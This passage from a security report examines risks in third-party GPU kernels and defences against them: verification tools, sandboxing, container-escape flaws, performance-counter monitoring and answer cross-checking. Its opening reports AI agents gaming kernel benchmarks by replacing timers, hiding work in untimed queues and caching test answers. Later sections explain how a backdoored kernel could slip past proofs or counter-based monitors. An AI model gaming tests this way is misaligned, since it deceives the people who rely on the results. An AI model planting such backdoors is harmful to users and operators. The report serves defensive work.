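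*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) describes a stricter benchmark that Sakana AI built later, and gives examples of kernels that had passed KernelBench with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. The company's original collection of about 30,000 kernels is still in use. NVIDIA's researchers had to filter out cheating kernels before comparing their own results with it, according to *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026).

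The problem has continued with newer systems. While building SOL-ExecBench, NVIDIA rejected 589 submissions from AI agents, or 14.5% of the total. Four tricks accounted for most of them:

| Trick | Submissions | Main repair |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating with 16-bit numbers and converting the result to 32-bit | 259 | Tighter tolerances |
| Replacing the functions that measure time | 134 | Checking that those functions have not changed |
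| Doing the work in a GPU queue that the timer ignores | 100 | Banning additional queues |
| Saving the answer from the correctness test and returning it in the speed test | 67 | Copying the inputs to new memory addresses |

NVIDIA also set a tolerance for each problem by running the reference repeatedly on random inputs and adding a 25% margin to the tolerance those runs required. An AI model reviewed every submission's code, and people checked the kernels that NVIDIA wanted to use as baselines.

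Other developers have found different fixes. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six tricks, including running a kernel and then ignoring its result, and counters them with an AI judge and a program that traces which code can run. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) tests kernels inside a complete system for serving language models, where hidden work shows up as a delay or a wrong answer.

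Some AI-written kernels pass tests without cheating but contain little new code. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 solved 23 problems correctly, but its own kernel did most of the computation in only 10. The other solutions relied mainly on existing library code. This isn't dangerous in itself, but it shows that a correct result reveals little about what code a package runs.

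Stricter tests can also show that a kernel is not worth using because it is slower than PyTorch. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) added hidden tests, a tighter tolerance and a fairer PyTorch baseline. With these changes, the average measured speed of GPT-5.5's kernels fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88 times.

*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) examined 2,638 kernels from a public collection to see what a weak test lets through. The kernels' developers had recorded a speed-up for each one, which suggests that the kernels had passed the developers' checks. Yet 39.5% failed for reasons unrelated to numerical tolerance. In most of these failures, the kernel replaced NaN (which marks an invalid calculation) or infinity with an ordinary number, which can hide a serious problem during training.

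Without that test, the failure rate was 8.7%. This is probably the better guide to everyday use, since many authors never meant their kernels to handle such values. About one accepted kernel in 11 still did something clearly wrong, such as giving different results on repeated runs or failing to run at all.

These findings matter more as agents begin to write kernels for the Hub. Hugging Face gives examples of kernels developed with agents, which can use speed measurements to guide their changes, much as the agents in SOL-ExecBench did. There is no evidence that any kernel on the Hub cheated in this way, but if an AI-written kernel gives wrong results, the agent may have caused them without the author intending it, and a malicious author could use that as an excuse.

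A malicious author could also copy the tricks. A package that can replace the timing functions can also replace the function that compares results, because both run in the same Python process. Testers can prevent this by saving the kernel's results to a file and comparing them in a separate process that never imports the kernel.

### Checking for memory errors

NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer runs a program and checks for invalid use of GPU memory, such as a write past the end of an array. It can also detect some races, in which two threads use the same memory in an unpredictable order. It needs no source code, so a user can try it on a kernel from the Hub.

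A clean result from Compute Sanitizer is only modest evidence of safety. In tests by Chatterjee and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, it found 20 of 56 planted memory errors and 9 of 23 planted races. It can report only errors that happen during the test, so it misses any that need an unusual input. It can also miss errors that do happen. Driscoll and colleagues found that it may not detect 64 threads reading an array with room for only 48 numbers if the array is in shared memory, a small, fast area used by threads in the same block.

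Compute Sanitizer can also miss a read that runs past one array into the next, because PyTorch often places both in one large block of memory. Testers can reduce the problem by setting `PYTORCH_NO_CUDA_MEMORY_CACHING`, which makes PyTorch request memory separately for each array.

*GPU-Fuzz* combined Compute Sanitizer with a way to generate unusual inputs. It defined rules for the valid settings of each operator, such as how the size of an image limits the size of a filter. A solver then produced combinations that followed the rules but were unlikely to appear in ordinary tests. The study found 13 previously unknown bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle, three widely used AI libraries. Five of the bugs corrupted memory without causing a visible error.

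GPU-Fuzz needed little computing power, trying about 52,000 inputs in each four-hour run on one GPU. Two experts took about a month to write the rules for 13 operators. Anyone testing a new kernel from the Hub would first have to write rules for it, unless it did the same job as one of those 13.

GPU-Fuzz can't detect wrong numbers, because it relies on Compute Sanitizer, which checks only how a kernel uses memory. GPU-Fuzz also varies the size and settings of the inputs rather than searching for particular values. It could find a deliberate memory error triggered by an odd image size, but would probably miss one triggered by two secret numbers in the image.

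### Proving that a kernel uses memory safely

A test covers only the inputs someone tries, while a proof can cover every allowed input. Chatterjee and colleagues built KernelArmor to prove that kernels have no memory errors or races. It works in three steps:

1. An AI model reads the kernel and adds notes stating what should be true at each point, such as "this position is inside the array".
2. A simple program removes the notes again and checks that the AI model changed nothing else.
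3. A verifier called VerCors tries to prove the notes. If it fails, the AI model revises them and tries again, up to a limit.

The user doesn't have to trust the AI model's judgement about the code, because VerCors checks its reasoning. But the proof holds only if the caller meets the conditions in the notes, such as providing a large enough array.

The researchers tried KernelArmor on 740 programs containing 1,370 kernels, most of them AI-written. It proved 11.4% of the programs safe, found potential bugs in 78.6% and reached no clear result on the rest. However, 311 of the 582 potential bugs were numbers growing too large to store, as in the image-shrinking kernel, and many of these would occur only with enormous arrays. It proved 25 of 28 carefully optimised programs safe.

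The AI model cost an average of $3.58 per program. In a separate experiment, a coding agent used KernelArmor's feedback while optimising kernels. All 77 runs ended with a kernel that KernelArmor could prove safe, compared with only 12 of 77 without the feedback. The kernels developed with feedback ran at 99% of the speed of those developed without it. Kernel authors could therefore offer such proofs with little loss of speed.

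A backdoor can easily pass this check, because a kernel that reads its input correctly and then writes a false result to the right location has no memory error. An attention kernel that reads every user's data in vLLM's shared pool may also pass, if the conditions treat the whole pool as one array the kernel is allowed to read.

### Proving that two kernels give the same results

Driscoll and colleagues addressed the problem of wrong answers with Volta, a tool that compares an optimised kernel with a simple reference version. Volta replaces each input number with a symbol, follows both kernels step by step, and produces a formula for each output. It then tries to prove that the two kernels' formulas are equal.

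Take a softmax of two scores, a and b. A simple kernel calculates the first share like this:

```
e^a / (e^a + e^b)
```

A faster kernel may first subtract the larger score, m, to keep the numbers small:

```
e^(a-m) / (e^(a-m) + e^(b-m))
```

Multiplying the top and bottom of the second formula by e^m gives the first, so the two kernels agree for all values of a and b.

This is much stronger than random testing because a rare trigger no longer helps the attacker. If the kernel checks whether the input `a` equals a secret number and takes a different path when it does, Volta does not analyse it, because it accepts only kernels whose path does not depend on the input values. If the attacker builds the trigger into the arithmetic instead, the kernel's formula should normally differ from the reference.

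Volta checked kernels for matrix multiplication, convolution and attention, including some written by people, some by AI models and some by a compiler. Each check took less than three minutes. Volta also found races in three of the seven kernels in a well-known NVIDIA tutorial. Those three relied on thread behaviour that NVIDIA no longer guarantees.

The proof has important limits, though:

| Limit of Volta | What this leaves open |
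|---|---|
| It needs fixed array sizes | A kernel may behave differently for a longer prompt |
| It treats numbers as exact | Rounding errors and lower precision do not show |
| It compares only the first block of threads | Another block may do something else |
| It reads PTX | The SASS in the package may be different |
| It does not support square roots or some newer ways of copying data | Many normalisation kernels and FlashAttention-3 are out of reach |

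For the ReLU kernel with a million numbers, the first block covers only 256. Volta could check all 3,907 blocks, but that would take much longer for a large model.

A determined attacker could exploit the rounding limit. If a kernel adds about a billion to a number and then subtracts the same amount, Volta treats the result as unchanged. On a GPU using 32-bit floating-point numbers, a small value such as 1 would come out as 0. Volta would also miss the most common trick in SOL-ExecBench, secretly using 16-bit numbers, because it ignores the loss of precision. Kernels therefore still need numerical tests even when a proof succeeds.

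The proof does not cover host code. Volta does not analyse the Python wrapper or the C++ function that launches the threads. KernelArmor reads host code when it is available, but only to extract facts such as the size of the arrays. A package could therefore contain a proven attention kernel and still steal the user's keys when it is imported.

One solution is to leave out the publisher's host code. If the library contains PTX, an engineer can extract it with NVIDIA's tools, check it with Volta, compile it and write a new function to launch it. The SASS comes from the PTX the engineer checked, and none of the publisher's code runs on the CPU. The new host code would be a few lines for ReLU, but writing it could take days for a large attention kernel with many versions and settings, and most people download kernels to avoid that kind of work.

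## Limiting and detecting damage when a kernel runs

If a malicious kernel passes every earlier check and goes into production, the operator can still limit what it steals or damages by restricting the process that loads it. These restrictions have to be in place before the program imports the kernel, because the publisher's code starts running on import.

### What each restriction prevents

The first step is to run the model in a separate process, under an account that holds no passwords or access keys, so that a kernel searching the disk for SSH keys finds none. On a cloud server, removing the key files may not be enough, because programs can get details of the server and, on some services, temporary access keys from a fixed internal address. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* recommends blocking that address for sandboxed programs.

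A model server has to answer requests but seldom needs to open a connection itself. If a firewall blocks new outgoing connections, a malicious kernel can't send data to its author, fetch more malware or report mining results. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* warns that such a rule can also break DNS, the system that turns website names into addresses. An operator who responds by allowing all DNS lookups gives malware a limited way to send out stolen data, by hiding it in the names it looks up.

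Making files read-only stops a kernel from altering the saved model or installing something that survives a restart. Most programs still need some writable space for temporary files, which the operator can erase at each restart.

An internal mirror is a company's own store of approved kernel builds. If production servers load kernels only from there, a malicious update on the Hub doesn't reach them. The company can also withdraw a bad build in one place.

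| Measure | What it limits | What the kernel can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account without credentials | Theft of keys and other users' files | Read the model and every request sent to it |
| No new outgoing connections | Sending out data, fetching malware, mining | Hide data in the model's answers |
| Read-only files | Lasting changes to the server | Change the copy of the model in memory |
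| Dedicated GPU or MIG partition | Reading or disrupting other programs' work on the card | Misuse everything in its own process |
| Internal mirror | Malicious updates | Whatever the approved build already does |

A dedicated GPU can be the most expensive of these, because it may sit idle for much of the day. A MIG partition costs less but depends on NVIDIA's driver to manage it. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24197* (2026) describes a flaw that could corrupt data or hang the system when someone changed the partitions.

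The software that enforces restrictions can have flaws too. In March 2026, NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime lets me give an AI agent GPU access* (2026) promoted OpenShell, a sandbox that offers GPU access while blocking network connections by default and restricting file access. In August, NVIDIA fixed a flaw, rated 9.9 out of 10 for severity, that let programs escape from OpenShell, and another that let them bypass some of its network rules, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026).

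### Why containers are weaker for GPU work

Many companies run models in containers. A container is a group of processes, with its own files and network settings, that the operating system keeps apart from the rest of the machine. All containers on a server share the host's operating system, including its drivers.

A container that uses a GPU has to communicate with NVIDIA's driver, which is large and complex and runs with the host's highest privileges. Malicious host code in a kernel package could send the driver a request that exploits a bug. Bastide (2025), writing for the security company Quarkslab, demonstrated two bugs in NVIDIA's open-source Linux driver that let an ordinary program read and change the operating system's own memory. In 2026 NVIDIA fixed another flaw in its Linux driver, with a severity score of 8.8, that could give an attacker higher privileges, according to an advisory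 from the UAE Cyber Security Council.

The software that connects containers to the GPU is a second weak point. When a container starts, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit runs a privileged helper program on the host to give the container access to the driver. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw in this step that NVIDIA disclosed on 15 July 2025 (CVE-2025-23266, severity score 9.0). The helper accepted settings from the container image (the files from which a container starts), so a malicious image could make the helper load a library from the image and take control of the host.

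A kernel downloaded into a running container would arrive too late to use this flaw, because the attack happens as the container starts. The main danger was to cloud services that let customers run their own images on shared GPU servers. Wiz had earlier used similar flaws to reach customer data at such services, Replicate and DigitalOcean.

NVIDIA has had to repair the toolkit repeatedly. Wiz bypassed the first fix for a 2024 escape, which led to a second fix in version 1.17.4. The 2025 flaw affected versions up to 1.17.7. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) records a further flaw, published on 1 July 2026, that let an attacker change something after the toolkit checked it but before the toolkit used it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* scores the flaw 8.5 and lists version 1.19.1 as the fix.

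At least one attacker appears to have used a GPU driver flaw in a real breach. NHN Cloud, which runs South Korea's National AI Data Center, disclosed on 6 December 2026 that an attacker had reached a container through a flaw in an NVIDIA driver. The company later found malicious code on some hypervisors, the programs that run customers' virtual machines. KBY Technologies notes that NHN Cloud has not named the flaw or explained how the attacker got from the container to the hypervisors. Nothing in the account suggests that the attacker used a malicious GPU kernel.

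gVisor, a sandbox that handles many of a container's requests to the operating system itself, gives only partial protection here. According to gVisor's *GPU Support*, it passes GPU requests on to NVIDIA's driver on the host. Its developers had ruled out a more ambitious goal at the start: gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023) lists extra isolation between GPU programs as a non-goal. Google Cloud accordingly warns that gVisor doesn't protect against every NVIDIA driver flaw and advises against time-sharing a GPU between sandboxed programs. gVisor can still help against flaws elsewhere in Linux, and its developers describe the slowdown as negligible.

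A virtual machine is usually a stronger barrier because it has its own operating system. If the operator assigns it a whole GPU, the driver runs inside it, so an attacker who exploits a driver bug still has to escape the virtual machine. Wiz recommends at least one barrier of this strength wherever customers share hardware.

Virtual machines have also failed to isolate code from the host. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports a flaw that exposed host memory in live sandboxes at the cloud company Vercel, though researchers ran code on the host only in lab tests. Virtual machines that share one GPU also depend on the NVIDIA software that divides it. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23284* (2025) records a flaw that might have let a malicious virtual machine run code in that software. The safest practical choice for an untrusted kernel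 is probably a virtual machine with its own GPU and no credentials.

### Confidential computing protects against the machine's owner

Confidential computing lets a customer use a cloud provider's server without giving the provider access to the data. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, so the provider's staff and hypervisor can't read it. NVIDIA's H100 extends this protection to the GPU, but the CPU has to support it too, through Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP or Arm CCA (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, *ShadowScope*, 2025).

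Before sending any secrets, the customer can request a signed report from the hardware on the software that started. If the report covers the kernel file, the customer can use it to confirm that the file is the one they approved, but not to check whether the file contains a backdoor.

A malicious kernel inside the protected environment of confidential computing receives decrypted data, because it couldn't process the data otherwise. It can read requests and change answers as it could on an ordinary server. Confidential computing may also make the attack harder to investigate, since the provider can't inspect the virtual machine's memory from outside.

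The protection also doesn't fix bugs in non-malicious kernels, and Ibn Ziad and colleagues point out that attackers can exploit memory errors even in such environments. Their proposed GPUArmor would check memory accesses while a kernel runs, and slowed kernels by an average of 2.3% in simulations. Its main design relies on the compiler to add some of the checks, so a malicious publisher could leave them out. A version that works without recompiling the kernel would avoid this problem, with a similar slowdown. Neither version would stop an attention kernel from reading other users' data in vLLM's shared memory pool if vLLM had reserved the pool as one block.

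### Comparing a kernel's behaviour with a recording

ShadowScope itself is a way to detect attacks while a kernel runs. It uses the GPU's performance counters, which record things like how many instructions the card has executed and how often it has read from memory. It works in three steps:

1. The operator runs trusted kernels and records how the counts change over time. This recording is the reference.
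2. The program launches a tiny marker kernel before and after each real one. The markers use an operation that is rare in ordinary kernels, so the monitor can see where each kernel begins and ends.
3. In production, the monitor compares each kernel's counts with its part of the reference. It raises an alarm after four poor matches in a row.

Comparing kernels one at a time makes the method less sensitive to normal variation, such as a delay between two kernels. The researchers tested four types of attack, using four to seven programs for each:

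| Attack | What it does | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | Uses an oversized input to make a kernel run other code | 96% | 9% |
| Mind control | Makes a neural network skip one of its kernels | 95% | 2% |
| Rowhammer | Reads memory rows repeatedly to flip bits nearby | 100% | 4% |
| Slow-down | Forces the memory chips to pause and refresh | 100% | 4% |

Some results were much weaker than these averages. For a sorting program, ShadowScope caught 87% of buffer overflows and raised false alarms in 25% of normal runs. The sorting program's kernels finished so quickly that the monitor got fewer than 20 readings from each, which could also be a problem for the many short kernels in a language model.

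Even a low rate of false alarms would be hard to manage on a busy server. If each request counted as one run, a 2% rate at 100 requests a second would mean two false alarms every second. Other programs running on the same card can make false alarms more likely. When the researchers ran a second program beside a neural network, the similarity between the network's normal runs fell from 0.98 to 0.90.

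The researchers also designed ShadowScope+, a hardware-assisted version that works only if the manufacturer builds a checking circuit into the GPU. In a simulation of the GTX 480, a card from 2010, it slowed programs by 4.6% on average, from 0.4% for a sorting program to 9.2% for a small image classifier. The researchers tested it against only the first two attacks.

ShadowScope assumes that the original kernel is benign and is attacked later, through a bug or by another program on the GPU, so its threat model doesn't cover a malicious publisher. It also assumes that nobody can tamper with the measurements. On NVIDIA GPUs, the software version has to collect its counts from within the same GPU context as the kernel, which normally means the same process, so malicious host code in a kernel package could interfere with the monitor.

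If the kernel was malicious from the start, the reference would include its malicious code. Take a backdoor that raises the score of the attacker's preferred answer, like the one in AiSPY's TensorRT extension, but written as a single formula:

```
K(s) = s + T × b
```

Here, s is the original score, b is the bonus, and T is 1 only when the trigger is present. The kernel checks for the trigger, multiplies and adds every time, so the counters record the same activity whether or not the score changes. ShadowScope might detect a cruder backdoor that copied large amounts of memory only after the trigger appeared.

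Recording the reference from another author's clean kernel wouldn't solve this. Two clean kernels can produce the same results with very different numbers of instructions and memory reads, so the monitor would constantly raise false alarms.

### Checking answers with a second implementation

Altered answers are the main harm that remains under isolation, because a model server has to send answers out. If another program acts on those answers, the damage can spread beyond the sandbox. For example, a customer-service model that can approve refunds could approve fraudulent ones whenever a request contains the trigger.

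An operator can check whether a kernel alters answers by rerunning some requests with the same weights and PyTorch's own kernels. Comparing the two texts word for word would cause many false alarms, because model output is often partly random. Even without randomness, a tiny rounding difference can change one word and everything after it.

A better method is to give the second copy of the model both the request and the finished answer. In one pass, it calculates how likely it would have been to choose each word of the answer, which usually takes much less time than writing the answer again. If a malicious kernel made the model insert a strange link or agree to something it would normally refuse, the second copy should assign some of the words a very low probability. The operator can set the alarm threshold by first measuring how much two trusted implementations differ.

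The comparison needs to run in its own process, as in tests before use. The program that delivers the answers to users should also save them for the comparison, since malicious host code could falsify records made in the model's process.

Tests before use are likely to miss a rare trigger, but an attacker has to use the trigger in production to benefit from it. An operator who checks a random 1% of answers has a 95% chance of checking at least one triggered answer after 299 triggered requests, or after 29 if they check 10%. An attacker who needs the trigger only once has a 99% chance of avoiding a 1% check, so for decisions such as large refunds, the operator should check every answer before acting on it.

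The comparison can miss some attacks. If the model was almost equally likely to write "approve" or "reject", a backdoor that always chose "approve" would look normal in any single answer. A kernel that copied data but returned correct results, as AiSPY's normalisation step did, would cause no mismatch, so the operator still has to block outgoing connections. Two implementations from the same publisher might also share a backdoor.

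A mismatch can occur even when the new kernel isn't malicious, because the kernel may have an ordinary bug or the weights may contain a backdoor that depends on rounding. Comparing the two kernels directly on the same inputs can show where their results diverge.

During training, the operator also has to compare changes to the weights, because a kernel could plant a backdoor in them that remains after the kernel is removed. One way is to occasionally repeat a training step from the same starting point with PyTorch's kernels.

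### One kernel from download to production

Suppose a company runs a copy of a language model on each of its eight GPUs, and together they answer 100,000 requests a day. A kernel from the Hub would let each GPU handle 10% more requests, so the company could do the same work with 0.73 fewer GPUs. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that is worth about $19,000 a year. An engineer's day costs an assumed $1,000.

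1. **Download.** An engineer fetches one exact commit on a computer without company keys, checks the signature and makes a lock file. This takes less than an hour.
2. **Review.** The engineer reads the source and rebuilds the kernel. This takes about two days and may not give a clear answer.
3. **Test.** The engineer runs the kernel in a virtual machine without a network connection and compares its results with PyTorch's in a separate process. This takes half a day and a few dollars of GPU time.
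4. **Approve.** A colleague checks the findings and copies the build to the internal mirror. Production servers use `load_kernel`, so they never download a build themselves. This takes a few hours.
5. **Trial.** One GPU uses the new kernel for a week while the other seven keep PyTorch's. The delay costs about $320 in lost savings.
6. **Production.** All eight GPUs use the kernel, with no credentials or outgoing connections and with read-only files. Every night, the company rents another GPU for an hour to check 1,000 of the day's answers. This costs about $1,100 a year, plus the time to investigate any mismatches.

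The first four stages take about three days of engineers' time, or $3,000. If each update takes half as long and the company accepts two a year, the first year costs about $8,000, well below the saving. With an update every month, engineers' time alone would cost $19,500 and cancel the saving.

Some false answers will reach customers before the overnight check. If an attacker used the trigger ten times a day, checking 1% of answers would take about a month to reach a 95% chance of catching a false one. A GPU reserved for immediate checks would cost about $26,000 a year, more than the kernel saves.

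Whether the savings justify the cost of review depends heavily on the number of GPUs. A company with 800 could save about $1.9 million a year and easily afford a thorough review. Someone with a single GPU would save about $2,400, less than the cost of the first review, and would usually do better to stay with PyTorch's own kernel.

If the nightly check finds a suspicious answer, the company can switch all eight GPUs back to PyTorch's kernel and keep the suspect build for investigation. It should then recheck as many saved answers as it can, starting with those that led to a payment or another action that is hard to reverse.
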